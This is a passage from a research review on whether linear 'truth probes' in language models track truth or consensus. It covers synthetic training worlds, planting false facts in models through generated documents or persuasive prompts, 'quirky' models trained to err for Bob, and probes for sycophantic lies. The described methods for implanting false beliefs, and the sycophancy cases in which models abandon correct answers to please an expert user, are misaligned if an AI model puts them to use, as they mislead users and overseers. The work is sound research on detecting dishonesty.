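The entropy of the true/false label is 1 bit when half of the examples are true, 0.72 bits when 80% are, and only 0.08 bits when 99% are. Models still learned to encode truth linearly when 99.9% of the examples were true, but the fully trained models did not when there were no false examples.

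The mechanism is easiest to follow in a simplified one-layer version. The model blends information about the subject and the attribute, and each contributes one positive and one negative term:

- "France" adds a prediction of Paris and subtracts France.
- "Paris" adds France and subtracts Paris.
- "Rome" adds Italy and subtracts Rome.

For "France Paris", all the terms cancel. For "France Rome", four terms remain: plus Paris, minus France, plus Italy and minus Rome. If each has length 1 and they point in unrelated directions, their combined length is √4 = 2.

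The model then divides its activations by their length, a standard step called normalisation. After a false pair the leftover terms make the activations longer, so the division weakens the prediction of "Madrid" for "Spain", which stays strong after a true pair. Normalisation also lets a linear probe detect truth, because whatever the true and false cases have in common comes out larger in the true ones. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without normalisation, no linear probe in this simplified model can separate true cases from false ones at the first attribute.

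A fully trained one-layer model with 512 subjects learned the facts within 1,000 batches, but the linear encoding of truth emerged only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. The same sequence occurred in slightly larger models trained on real sentences from CounterFact, which the researchers paired so that both were true or both were false.

It is less clear that ordinary text has this structure. Ravfogel and colleagues cite a set of news articles in which two "certainly false" events appeared together about twice as often as expected by chance. But in that labelling scheme, "false" marks an event that the article presents as not having happened, so a true sentence such as "The bridge did not collapse" can contain one. The figures show that negated events cluster in articles, which is only weak evidence that false claims do.

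More importantly for a probe dataset, the true attribute in this world is always the most frequent. Even if only 20% of the examples were true, each subject would appear with its correct attribute about 20% of the time and with each of the 511 wrong ones about 0.16% of the time. So a probe that detects the most common answer would get every item right.

A small change would separate the two. Suppose the generator gives each subject one fixed wrong attribute, so that false examples always pair France with Rome and Spain with Oslo. If 70% of the examples are false, Rome becomes the majority answer. Distinguishing true examples from false ones would help the model's predictions as much as before, so training would still favor encoding the difference. But the data would again contain two interchangeable sets of examples, differing only in size.

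### Correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems

Mathematics can break this symmetry because correct answers follow from rules that a model may learn. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with an incorrect one, so correct solutions were no more frequent than incorrect ones.

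The experiment compares random errors with consistent ones. Random errors have no pattern, so the false answer might be 2*x* + 11 where the correct one is 2*x* + 15. Consistent errors follow the same false rule throughout, such as *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c*.

An obvious way to test such a model is to take the correct solution and one incorrect solution, and check which the model considers more probable. This test favours the correct answer even if the model has no preference for it. Suppose that a problem has one correct answer and twelve possible wrong ones. Half of the training solutions are correct, but the model doesn't remember which error went with which problem. If it simply copies the frequencies, it assigns

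- 0.5 to the correct answer
- 0.5/12, or about 0.04, to each wrong answer.

The correct answer wins all twelve comparisons, although the model gives truth and error equal weight overall. Krestnikov therefore measures

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible error)),

which is exactly 0.5 for this model. The 86-million-parameter model scored as follows on random errors, with an average of 12 possible errors per problem:

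| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct solution wins against the error in the training text | 87.4% |
| Share when the only error counted is the one in the training text | 77.6% |
| Share when all possible errors count | 59.0% |

The last figure shows a real preference for the correct answer, but a much smaller one than the other figures suggest. It varied by less than a point across four training runs.

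Probe datasets can have the same problem. A dataset may pair "The city of Paris is in France" with one false sentence that could name any of dozens of other countries. A probe that tracks how often a city and a country appear together will judge nearly every such pair correctly. To separate truth from frequency, a dataset has to pair each true statement with a specific false one that is at least as common in the training text.

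### Consistent false rules

The preference disappeared when the errors followed a single rule:

| Parameters | Share against random errors | Share against a consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The figures for small models are low because these models spread probability over answers that never occur in the training text, and adding up many possible errors counts all of that probability against the correct answer. The low figures therefore don't show that small models prefer errors. In a related test with no errors in the training text, the smallest model gave the correct answer a probability of only 64.1%, while the largest gave it 99.7%. The right-hand column falls slightly short of 50% mainly because the false solutions are a little shorter, which makes them more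 probable. On solutions of equal length, the range is 46.7% to 49.3%.

An earlier version of the paper explained the preference by compression. A correct rule compactly describes thousands of answers, whereas random errors must be memorised one by one, so training might favour truth because it takes less information to store. The main evidence came from worlds with several false rules. With one false rule, the correct solution won 47% of the comparisons, and with two it won 79%.

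Krestnikov has since withdrawn that argument, because the jump comes from the measurement trap. Two false rules split the probability of error between two answers, so each wrong answer becomes easier to beat. The share that counts all errors barely changed, from 47.9% with one false rule to 47.8% with two. Another test varied the number of constants a false rule had to store, from 1 to 64. If compression were the cause, the correct share should have risen as the false rules became more complicated, but at 86 million parameters it fell from 55.6% to 51.3%.

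The 55.6% result is an exception to the main pattern, because the model favored the truth even though the errors followed a single consistent rule. That rule changed only the first multiplication in each solution and left the rest correct. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this result.

Whether the model can predict the error seems to matter more. In larger models (474 million parameters) tested on new problems, the correct share was 54.9% when the errors were random and 43.4% when a digit in the problem determined which error appeared. The model may have moved towards the false system in the second case, or it may have become less sure of the correct answer, and the saved results don't show which. The correct answer still beat the specific error the digit selected.

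These results bear on popular misconceptions, which are usually consistent. People who are wrong about bats' eyesight, for example, nearly all make the same mistake of saying that bats are blind. When a consistent error is also more common than the truth, the model favors the error. The smallest model favored the false rule in 72% of comparisons when that rule made up 60% of the solutions, in 85% when it made up 70%, and in 90% when it made up 80%. The measurement trap doesn't affect these figures because each problem has only one false answer.

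Random errors are easier to overcome. With four different errors for every correct solution, a model that copied frequencies would assign the correct answer a probability of 20%. The 86-million-parameter model assigned it 36.1%, or 31.4% when all solutions had the same length. So a model can assign a truth more probability than its share of the documents, even when that share is a fifth, provided that the other documents disagree with one another.

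Krestnikov measured answer probabilities and did not train truth probes, so these results don't show how the models encode the two kinds of solution. A probe could still separate the two kinds in a model that gives each a 50% probability, just as a probe separated true from false answers in Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic experiments.

### Sources with a track record

If a consistent error is more common than the truth, a model needs some basis other than frequency to reject it, perhaps that the truth comes from better sources. Averaging out mistakes, by contrast, requires no information about sources.

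Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, show how much averaging alone can improve a model's accuracy. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on text by simulated experts who wrote about an invented world, each making independent mistakes. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. When it sampled answers according to their probabilities, it was about as accurate as a single expert. The correct answer was evidently in the minority but still more common than any single error. The model was copying the most frequent answer, which fails when the experts share a mistake. Abreu and colleagues argue that a model can still succeed in that case if experts write more about the subjects they know, but this also works by making the truth more frequent.

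Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model can learn to rely more on reliable sources. They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and added definitions of the aliases, each beginning with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with a separate set of questions and answers about the person, and definitions with the second tag never did. They then trained the model on new tagged definitions, without any questions. Its answers afterward drew more on the new definitions with the reliable tag.

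The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs, and noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters. One result doesn't fit this pattern well, because on a more direct test of who an alias referred to, the model did better with definitions that had a completely new tag than with those that had the reliable one. *Taken out of context* (2023) reports a clearer effect with two invented news outlets. After fine-tuning, models gave the answers of whichever outlet agreed more often with unattributed text.

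In these experiments, the less reliable source was not also the more common one. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) come closer to setting a claim's source against its frequency. They invented biographies for 1,000 people and attributed conflicting versions to two groups of made-up newspapers. For some people, additional biographies without a source supported one group's version, by up to nine to one. For the others, there was exactly one biography from each group. On this second set of people, LLaMA-2-7B came to prefer the version from the group that had more support in the first set, even though both versions were equally common.

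The model had therefore learned something about the newspapers. But a newspaper counted as reliable because most of the other text agreed with it, so the experiment shows that a model can use consensus about some facts to judge others, not that it will follow a good source when the majority contradicts it.

### A world in which the majority is wrong

The proposed design below would test that directly. Every fact appears in ten documents, seven wrong and three right, and the three right ones come from sources that are reliable elsewhere. The seven wrong documents must all give the same answer. If they gave seven different ones, the truth would be the most common answer, and a model could find it by repeating the most common answer.

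Suppose the world has a river with a port on its south bank, and each fact is about which side of the river an invented town is on. Seven documents begin with the name of an ordinary newspaper and say that Velmora is north of the river. Three begin with the name of a survey office and correctly say that it is south of the river.

"Reliable elsewhere" needs a meaning other than "agrees with most documents". Travel notes without a source could provide it. If a town lies north of the river, its note says that the road to the port crosses a bridge, and if it lies south, the note says that it doesn't. The notes are always right, but they cover only some of the towns. In those towns:

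- the three survey documents agree with one another and are right 90% of the time
- the seven newspaper documents agree with one another and are right 50% of the time, independently of the surveys.

The majority answer is then no better than a coin toss, and whenever surveys and newspapers disagree, the surveys are right 90% of the time. For the test towns, the researcher leaves out the notes and always puts the surveys on the right side. Two idealised models would behave as follows:

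| Measurement on the test towns | Frequency-copying model | Source-weighing model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true location in a sentence without a source | 30% | Between 30% and 90% |
| Probability of the travel note that fits the true location | 30% | 90% |
| AUROC of a truth probe trained on towns where all documents are right | Well below 0.50 | Well above 0.50 |

The first row doesn't separate the models well because training rewards a model for predicting documents, and 70% of the documents about the town's location are wrong. A model could estimate the location correctly and still predict the common falsehood. The travel notes are a better test because in training they are always consistent with the town's true location. The AUROC predictions assume that the activations encode the model's estimate linearly.

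The reliability of the seven newspapers needs care. Suppose instead that all ten documents made their errors independently, with survey documents right a fraction *r* of the time and newspaper documents right a fraction *u* of the time. With two possible locations that are equally likely at the outset, the odds in favour of the surveys' answer would be

(*r*/(1 − *r*))³ × ((1 − *u*)/*u*)⁷.

With *r* = 0.9, the odds are about 43 to 1 for the surveys when *u* = 0.6 and about 22 to 1 against them when *u* = 0.8. A model that sided with the majority in the second case would be weighing the evidence correctly, but the experiment would count its answer as a failure.

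One control that would make the result easier to interpret is a version of the world where the travel notes are random, so that the surveys have no track record. If the probe still ranks the true locations higher, it is responding to something else about the survey documents. Krestnikov's 85% for a false rule in 70% of the solutions gives a rough idea of what to expect without any clues about sources, though it comes from mathematics and a very small model.

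The researcher should also include towns with ten correct documents and no travel note. A model that can't complete the notes for these towns can't connect locations with routes, whatever it has learned about sources. This is a real risk. When Abreu and colleagues asked a one-billion-parameter model to combine two facts known to different experts, it succeeded 34% of the time, against a baseline of 20%. Letting it write out the intermediate step raised its success rate to over 60%.

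Source names should come at the start of each document. Li and colleagues found that their model's activations grouped the newspapers by reliability when the names came first, but not when they came last. The total number of documents from each source should not depend on its reliability. *The Synthetic Web* (2026), which builds a miniature internet for testing AI agents, follows this rule by drawing each site's publication frequency separately from its credibility. Here, adding documents about unrelated subjects could equalize the totals for surveys and newspapers.

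A researcher using a pre-trained model also needs names the model has never encountered. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) creates conflicts by changing one attribute of a fictional person, place or product, and removes any proper name that has a Wikipedia article.

A probe that scores well might still be detecting what the surveys report, which is the invented world's counterpart of "accepted by the scientific community". This can be tested on the 10% of towns with travel notes where the surveys are wrong and the notes reveal the truth. If the probe agrees with the notes there, it isn't just following the surveys, the better source overall.

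### Small worlds and natural text

Truth in each of these worlds is a regularity in text: what the designated speakers say, the most frequent attribute, the output of a mathematical rule, or the location that fits the travel notes. A critic could fairly say that probes trained on such worlds detect the regularity and that calling it truth adds nothing.

The objection is weaker than it looks, because a language model trained on real text also learns about the world from regularities in text. But a real fact usually produces many regularities at once. That bats can see, for example, affects what people write about bats' eyes, hunting and behaviour in daylight. A synthetic world can show whether a model *can* use a particular regularity, but not whether that regularity is strong enough in ordinary text to matter.

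Krestnikov found a hint that such connections between facts help. When problems included checks that linked them to other kinds of mathematics, the correct solution beat a consistent false rule in 60.5% of comparisons at 86 million parameters, up from 51.4%. The result needs repeating because it comes from pairwise comparisons in only two training runs and lacks the measure that counts all possible errors.

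The models' small size is another limitation. Joshi and colleagues' models had four layers, and most of Ravfogel and colleagues' had one to three. In Krestnikov's work, a preference for truth over random errors appeared only at 86 million parameters in the main experiment, and only at around 400 million on new problems. The pattern then persisted up to 3.08 billion parameters, which is still small. But small experiments are quick to repeat. Ravfogel and colleagues trained each of their synthetic models in half an hour or less on old graphics cards, so a researcher could run the river world dozens of times with different names and proportions before trying a larger model.

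Evidence from natural language is mixed. Ravfogel and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B gave the correct answer about 4.5 times as much probability after two true sentences as after two false ones. Adding the truth direction to the model's activations tended to raise the lower probability. These results fit their account but don't show that Llama learned the direction the way the toy model did.

Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca, an early chatbot, on true answers from TruthfulQA. Its share of truthful answers to unrelated TruthfulQA questions rose from 39% to 74%, according to an automatic judge. On a separate set of misconceptions, human judges found a rise from 54% to only 59%, well within the margin of error. Style cues in TruthfulQA's answers may explain part of the larger gain.

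Krestnikov's result for consistent errors did carry over to real text. In Wikipedia paragraphs where every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo", the original version won only 46% to 49% of comparisons.

Weighing sources by reliability has the least support outside synthetic worlds. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much already-trained models changed their views when a user attributed a claim to a real source. The changes were almost unrelated to the source's reliability (a correlation of 0.03) and only slightly more related to its popularity (0.07). The models did have some information about reliability, since their own ratings of the sources correlated at 0.41 with established ones. *Believe It or Not* (2025) likewise found that the apparent credibility of documents had little effect on how well models absorbed false facts from them.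 A model may therefore encode which sources are reliable without using this to decide what is true, in which case a probe for truth would find only the majority view.

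## Can disagreement be planted in a finished model or its prompt?

Most experiments with synthetic worlds use small models. Researchers can also plant a disagreement in a large, finished model that already has information about the real world, either by training it further on documents that contradict a fact or by writing a prompt in which somebody gets the fact wrong. Neither method requires a survey or a new model. But a planted error isn't necessarily a belief that most people hold, so researchers need to justify what they take the error to represent in each design.

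### False facts in new documents

Bakers typically bake cakes at about 350°F. In *Believe It or Not* (October 2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues described a world where the standard is 450°F. They had a language model turn the description into 40,000 documents, including news articles, academic papers and textbooks, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on these plus 40,000 ordinary web pages. They planted 24 false facts this way, usually one at a time.

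They then trained an ordinary truth probe on each edited model, using 200 true and false answers to general knowledge questions, and applied it to questions about the planted fact. For most facts, the probe classified the planted answer as true and the original one as false. The main exceptions were planted facts that contradict basic knowledge, such as "Gravity follows an inverse cube law".

This shows that a probe can follow the claims in documents. Only the documents changed, not the facts about baking, and the probe was trained on general knowledge questions unrelated to ovens. The models usually began to favour the planted fact after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens, which is a tiny fraction of a large model's original training data.

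The model also behaved as if cakes bake at 450°F. It used the planted facts in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and usually defended them against a second model that argued for the truth. A probe that perfectly reported the model's best estimate of the truth would therefore have reversed its classifications too, so this result doesn't show that the probe tracks consensus instead of that estimate. The same ambiguity arises when a period model's probe gives a high score to "The continents have never moved".

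### Probes built to find the planted facts

A more demanding test is whether *any* linear probe can still tell the planted falsehoods from truths. Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts they hadn't planted. They trained probes to separate true statements from false ones on 59 of these 60 topics, then tested them on the remaining topic.

| Type of planted falsehood | Example | Result |
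|---|---|---|
| Event after the training cutoff | "Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in Jan 2025" | Missed all |
| Event before the cutoff | "In 2022, Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf" | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | "Roman concrete self-heals by absorbing atmospheric methane" | Detected |
| Blatant error | "Gravity follows an inverse cube law" | Detected |

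No earlier text contradicted the claim about Indonesia, so the model's activations may contain nothing that marks it as false. The claim about Roman concrete conflicts with other things the model had learned, and a probe could detect some trace of that conflict. The two claims differ much as a myth that nearly all texts repeat differs from one that clashes with well-documented facts.

But the trace may not be disbelief. Slocum and colleagues planted true facts alongside the false ones so that a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising synthetic documents. They found, however, that one such probe responded partly to whether text was hypothetical and how "normal" it seemed. The synthetic documents also contained far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages. A builder who plants both truths and falsehoods should therefore check that the two sets of documents express equal surprise.

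Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of each document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. The notice weakened the planted belief only when the error was blatant. A model can apparently learn a claim from text that declares the claim false, at least when the rest of the text asserts it at length, so a warning may not cancel out the passage it accompanies. This is not good evidence that debunking articles spread myths to models, because those articles don't assert the myth at length.

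Training the probe on the edited model adds a complication, because the new documents may also have changed how the model encodes ordinary facts. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) instead fits its probes to the unmodified model and then applies them to each retrained version. The probes use 1,600 statements in the style of Marks and Tegmark and reach held-out AUROCs of 0.947 on Qwen3-14B and 0.966 on Llama-3.3-70B. This keeps the probe the same across versions, but if retraining shifts the activations, a fixed probe may fail for that reason alone. A quarter of the statements come from CommonClaim, whose labels record common knowledge, so the probes are partly a measure of consensus.

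For a consensus dataset, the main weakness of these experiments is that all the new documents support the planted answer. The researcher could instead write 70% of them to support the planted answer and 30% to support the true one, as in the river world. The model would then have learned the truth from both its original training and a minority of the new text.

### Models that err for Bob

Planted documents often replace the model's answer, whereas Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to keep two. When the name Alice appears in the prompt, the model learns to give correct answers, and when the name Bob appears, it learns to make a systematic error. Each of 12 datasets has its own error:

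| Question | When Bob says yes |
|---|---|
| Is this city the capital of its region? | It is the region's largest city |
| Is this city in the Northern hemisphere? | Its longitude is greater than zero |
| Did this person write this book? | The first name is right |
| Is this sum correct? | It is the true sum with its first digit raised by one |

Mallen and colleagues trained eight base models on each dataset, producing 96 "quirky" models. They fitted probes on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. Since Bob never appeared in the probes' training data, they couldn't learn to treat his name as a sign of error.

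On Alice's prompts, the correct answer is always the one the model is about to give, so a probe could learn either (Jayabahu cites this as the closest earlier observation of aliasing). On Bob's prompts the two come apart. Mallen and colleagues measured how much of the correct answer a probe recovers as

recovered share = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained and tested on Alice's prompts with correct labels. The floor is the AUROC of a probe that learns Bob's answers on Bob's prompts and is then scored against the truth.

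The best method, logistic regression on pairs of activations for the two possible answers, recovered 89% of the gap. When Mallen and colleagues trained it only on Alice's easiest questions and tested it on Bob's hardest, it still recovered 75%. Its AUROC in that test was 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

So even when the model gave the wrong answer, probes trained on ordinary examples could usually recover the correct one. Probes on the middle layers tended to do so, while those on later layers sometimes matched the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer whose margin over chance on Alice's prompts was at least 95% of the best layer's margin. This rule requires no labels for the cases where truth and error diverge.

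The capitals dataset is the most interesting one here because Bob's error is close to the popular mistake about Philadelphia. It is also one of the least informative. With a floor of 0.89 and a ceiling of 0.93, there was almost no gap to recover. Mallen and colleagues explain that the models had trouble learning this error. The largest city is also the capital in many regions, so Bob's answers are often right. A better version would use only regions where the largest city is not the capital.

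The figure would probably be lower than 89% for real misconceptions. The model was trained partly to answer correctly for Alice, so it had to retain the truth. Ordinary training text doesn't force a model to keep the correct answer to a question that most writers get wrong.

The training method used to plant the error also matters. Mallen and colleagues mainly used LoRA, which changes a model through a small set of added weights. In a comparison that left out their largest model, the best probe recovered 76% of the gap on hard questions after LoRA and 69% after training that changed all the weights. An error learned during pretraining affects all the weights from the start and could be even harder to separate from the truth.

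### Alice's opinion in the prompt

It is even easier to leave the model unchanged and put the error in the prompt. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) tested this on the task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews and randomly added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" to each review.

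They studied unsupervised methods such as Contrast-Consistent Search, which needs no truth labels. If *p*₊ and *p*₋ are the probe's probabilities for the two versions of an answer, it minimises

(*p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1)² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)².

A probe that assigns a probability of 1 to the answer Alice favours and 0 to the other makes both terms zero, so it satisfies the method just as well as a probe that follows the review.

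When prompts to DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model included Alice's opinion, Contrast-Consistent Search and two simpler unsupervised methods predicted that opinion accurately but failed to predict the sentiment of the review. They had predicted sentiment well without her opinion in the prompt. Adding either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt had a similar effect. Accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, and two of the methods learned to predict which word had been added.

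Logistic regression trained on correct labels worked well in all these experiments, which shows that the activations still encoded the answer despite Alice's opinion. Because her opinion was random, this was a four-cell fit with her opinion in place of consensus.

Alice is only one person, but the prompt also says "Everyone agrees with her, and they always copy her answers." Her opinion therefore represents everyone's, which makes it closer to a consensus than most planted errors are. However, every prompt includes this sentence, so the results can't show whether it made any difference. Testing a version in which nobody agrees with Alice would show whether the probes respond to a consensus or to any opinion at all.

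The probes may not respond to opinions either. The words "positive" and "negative" appear both in Alice's view and in the answer under test, so a probe could be detecting whether the two words match, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. Their next experiment makes this explanation less likely. The model had to name the topic of a text, and the prompt contained examples in which Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because "she doesn't like capitalism". The prompt didn't state her answer to the final question, so a probe had no stated answer to compare.

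Almost half of the 50 Contrast-Consistent Search probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, then gave the answer Alice would have given about companies, although they were accurate on other topics. The other unsupervised methods mostly gave the correct topic. A probe can therefore pick up an opinion that the prompt only implies, but much less consistently than one the prompt states.

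The strongest prompting result for ordinary truth probes comes from Slocum and colleagues, who also tried to plant their 24 facts with persuasive instructions at the start of a conversation. Standard probes again classified most of the planted claims as true and the original facts as false. Yet the models often abandoned the planted claims when told to reason from first principles or when challenged by another model. The probes' classifications matched the prompt even though the models' later answers showed that the models still had the correct information.

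Prompts are convenient for testing many facts because they avoid a separate training run for each one. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trains a model once on documents that each begin with a marked false fact, so that it learns to treat any fact in that position as something it learned in pretraining. On some tests this works almost as well as training on documents about each fact separately, but on others it works less well.

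### A professor's answer and a politician's party

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) extended Farquhar's approach to more methods and more natural material. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a school maths problem with one correct and one incorrect solution, and asked which was more correct. In one version, they added "a professor said the answer is" to the prompt, followed by the answer from a randomly chosen solution. In two other versions, they instead changed the punctuation or the verb tense of a randomly chosen solution.

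| Feature added at random | Change in accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor's endorsement | Fell by more than 10 percentage points |
| Unusual punctuation | Stayed within 5 points |
| Past or future tense | Stayed within 2 points |

The methods included prompts, unsupervised probes and a truth probe trained on Marks and Tegmark's number comparisons. The professor's view affected most of them more than the changes in style did. Canavan and colleagues attribute this to the view being more prominent in the model's activations.

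A fall of ten points understates how often a method follows the professor. Suppose a method is right 80% of the time without the endorsement, and with it follows the professor on a share *f* of the problems and works as before on the rest. The professor is right half the time, so its accuracy is

0.8(1 − *f*) + 0.5*f* = 0.8 − 0.3*f*.

A fall to 70% means that *f* is one third. Reporting accuracy separately for problems where the professor is right and where the professor is wrong would measure *f* directly, because *f* is the difference between the two accuracies. In the example, they would be 87% and 53%.

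The political test uses LIAR, a collection of statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each statement has a label for factual correctness and another for political stance, and the two are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked about stance, every method's predictions matched stance better than correctness. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, the predictions still matched stance better for every method except combinations of many unsupervised probes. The probe trained on "larger than" statements also matched stance better, although its training data contained nothing political.

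That result needs careful interpretation, because many political claims concern obscure votes and budget figures. A model with eight billion parameters may have little information about whether these claims are accurate, which would pull any probe's score for correctness towards chance. Missing information doesn't explain why the predictions correlated with stance, but it does limit what LIAR can show. The dataset is better for finding out what a probe tracks when the model lacks the facts than for testing whether the probe tracks politics even when the model represents the truth.

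In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan and colleagues found a similar pattern with political questions that have no correct answer. They mixed maths solutions with claims about how society should be run and gave them to Llama 3.1 70B. A good method would give the opinions intermediate scores. Several methods ranked correct maths solutions above incorrect ones with an AUROC of over 0.8, but every method without correct labels for these statements was about as confident on the opinions as on the maths. One prompting method classified all politically liberal answers as correct.

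Political stance differs from consensus, since the public in many countries is split roughly in half. If the people who wrote the training text lean one way, stance may be closer to consensus among them. These results are a strong reason to balance stance across the four cells, as with the survey statements.

### Lies that the user wants to hear

The studies by Farquhar and Canavan mainly test unsupervised methods. Ying and colleagues found that the problem also affects supervised probes, using two datasets in which the user's belief or expectation opposes the truth.

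In the sycophancy set, Llama 3.3 70B answers each multiple-choice science question twice. The second time, the prompt includes a biography of an expert user, such as a physics professor at Stanford, who claims that a particular answer is right. A case counts as a lie if the model abandons its original answer for the user's, and as honest if the user favours the model's original answer and the model repeats it. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't distinguish them by detecting agreement.

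The expectation-inverted set consists of true and false statements that follow an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. False statements count as honest because they fit the instruction, and true statements count as lies because they violate it.

On these two sets, probes trained on plain statements had an AUROC of only about 0.55. A single probe trained on all the sets together did well on each. The low score therefore means only that training on plain statements doesn't find the information, not that the activations lack it.

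The sycophancy AUROC could also be near 0.50 if the probe were working correctly. A model that hears a different answer from a physics professor may sensibly revise its estimate, and the model changed its answer most often when it had been unsure. If the new answer was its best estimate, it wasn't a lie, and a working truth probe should score it like an honest answer. Keeping only cases where the model's original answer was correct gave similar results, but the model may have been unsure in those cases too. Replacing the expert with a user who admits to guessing would help, though the model would probably change its answer less often, and it did so only 8.5% of the time even with experts.

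Training models to be chat assistants seems to be one cause of low probe scores on sycophancy. In a separate comparison, probes trained on four kinds of plain statement scored 0.74 on sycophancy in two Llama models before this training, but afterwards scored 0.62 in the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 in the smaller one. A probe's result on planted opinions therefore depends on which version of the model a researcher uses, so it would be sensible to test both.

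The expectation-inverted result is easier to misread, because its labels don't record literal truth. A probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would score 0 on them and a probe that tracked compliance with the request would score 1, so the plain probes' score of 0.55 means they did neither reliably. A probe trained on the inverted set scored about 0.28 on plain truths. Flipping its sign would turn this into 0.72, so it had apparently learned something about literal truth, but with true and false swapped.

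The successful joint probe is trained on labels that mark "Paris is in France" as honest in an ordinary setting and as a lie when the user has asked for falsehoods. To fit both labels, it has to combine the statement's truth with what the user expects, so it is not quite a truth probe. This is the exclusive-or pattern from the discussion of famous myths. Such a probe is useful for detecting dishonesty, but separating truth from expectation would mean relabeling the inverted set by literal truth and retraining the joint probe. Such choices matter because the eight probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested differ most, they note, in the composition of their training data.

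### Hiding the cue

In all the prompt experiments, the disagreement is visible in the text, so a probe might respond to the words that express it. Some newer datasets reduce this risk. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trains sycophancy probes on conversations in which a professor asserts something and the model either agrees or corrects an error. In 29% of the honest examples, the professor is right and the model agrees, so a probe that has only learned to detect agreement will misclassify them.

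That is a good control, but an overall score can hide its result. An agreement detector would rank every sycophantic reply above the 71% of honest replies that disagree, and tie with the other 29%. Its AUROC would be

0.71 + 0.29/2 ≈ 0.86,

which many readers would take for a decent sycophancy probe. The fix is to report the score on the honest agreements separately, where an agreement detector gets 0.50.

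*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* goes further and keeps the reply identical. The user asserts a true or a false value, and the model answers "Yes, that's right." either way. The dataset includes only facts that a model judges correctly, which removes cases of ignorance. The user believes every claim, so these pairs fill only two cells of a four-cell design, believed truths and believed falsehoods. Adding users who reject the same claims would fill the other two.

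To make the opinion stand for consensus, a builder could replace the professor or user with a survey result. The prompt would say that 80% or 20% of US adults believe a statement, and each true and false statement would appear with both figures. Suppose a probe's average scores are as follows:

| | "80% believe it" | "20% believe it" |
|---|---|---|
| True statement | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| False statement | 0.9 | 0.1 |

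The stated consensus has an average effect of 0.6 (the mean of 0.4 and 0.8), and truth has an average effect of 2.2 (the mean of 2.0 and 2.4). The statement is the same in both columns, so its topic, fame and likelihood can't explain the 0.6. The percentage in the prompt might explain it, so some prompts should use 80% and 20% for something irrelevant, such as the share of people who answered by phone.

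A survey is also evidence about whether a claim is true. If a model has no firm information about the claim, its estimate can reasonably rise when the survey shows that most people believe it, and a good truth probe's score should rise too. The test is therefore cleanest on questions that the model answers confidently without the survey.

A probe that does not respond to percentages stated in the prompt could still track the consensus a model absorbed in pretraining. A sentence in a prompt may affect the activations differently from millions of web pages in the training data, and nobody seems to have compared the two effects. A dataset builder could compare them using misconceptions that have real survey figures, by checking whether the probes that respond most to a stated percentage also give popular errors high scores when the prompt mentions no survey.

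## If a probe passes these tests, has it found truth?

Suppose a probe scores disbelieved truths above popular falsehoods on several of these datasets. It isn't following the consensus that those statements contradict, but other properties could produce the same ranking. Each of them differs from truth on some kind of statement, which a builder can add to the dataset:

| What the probe may track | Where it would differ from truth |
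|---|---|
| Plausibility | False statements that sound more natural than the true version |
| Coherence with other claims | Isolated truths, and falsehoods that support one another |
| The opinion of the best-informed people the model can simulate | Facts that the model can work out but those people would get wrong |
| The model's own best estimate | Statements on which the model is confidently wrong |

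### The remaining rivals

Plausibility is the easiest alternative explanation to rule out. A probe trained only on text likelihood will rank the false statement above the true one in some pairs, and a truth probe should rank those pairs correctly.

Coherence is harder to separate from truth. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) require a belief-like representation to be coherent, but they consider this too weak alone, because what most Westerners believe is roughly coherent too. There is also some evidence that probes respond to agreement with a body of text. Ying and colleagues tested several kinds of truth, including fictional truth, with statements such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". Probes trained on these statements transferred well to facts about the real world, and vice versa. A probe for literal truth should give the Frodo sentence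 a low score, since Frodo never existed. But most readers would take the sentence to be about the story, and the model may do the same. Starting each sentence with "In real history" would make the test fairer.

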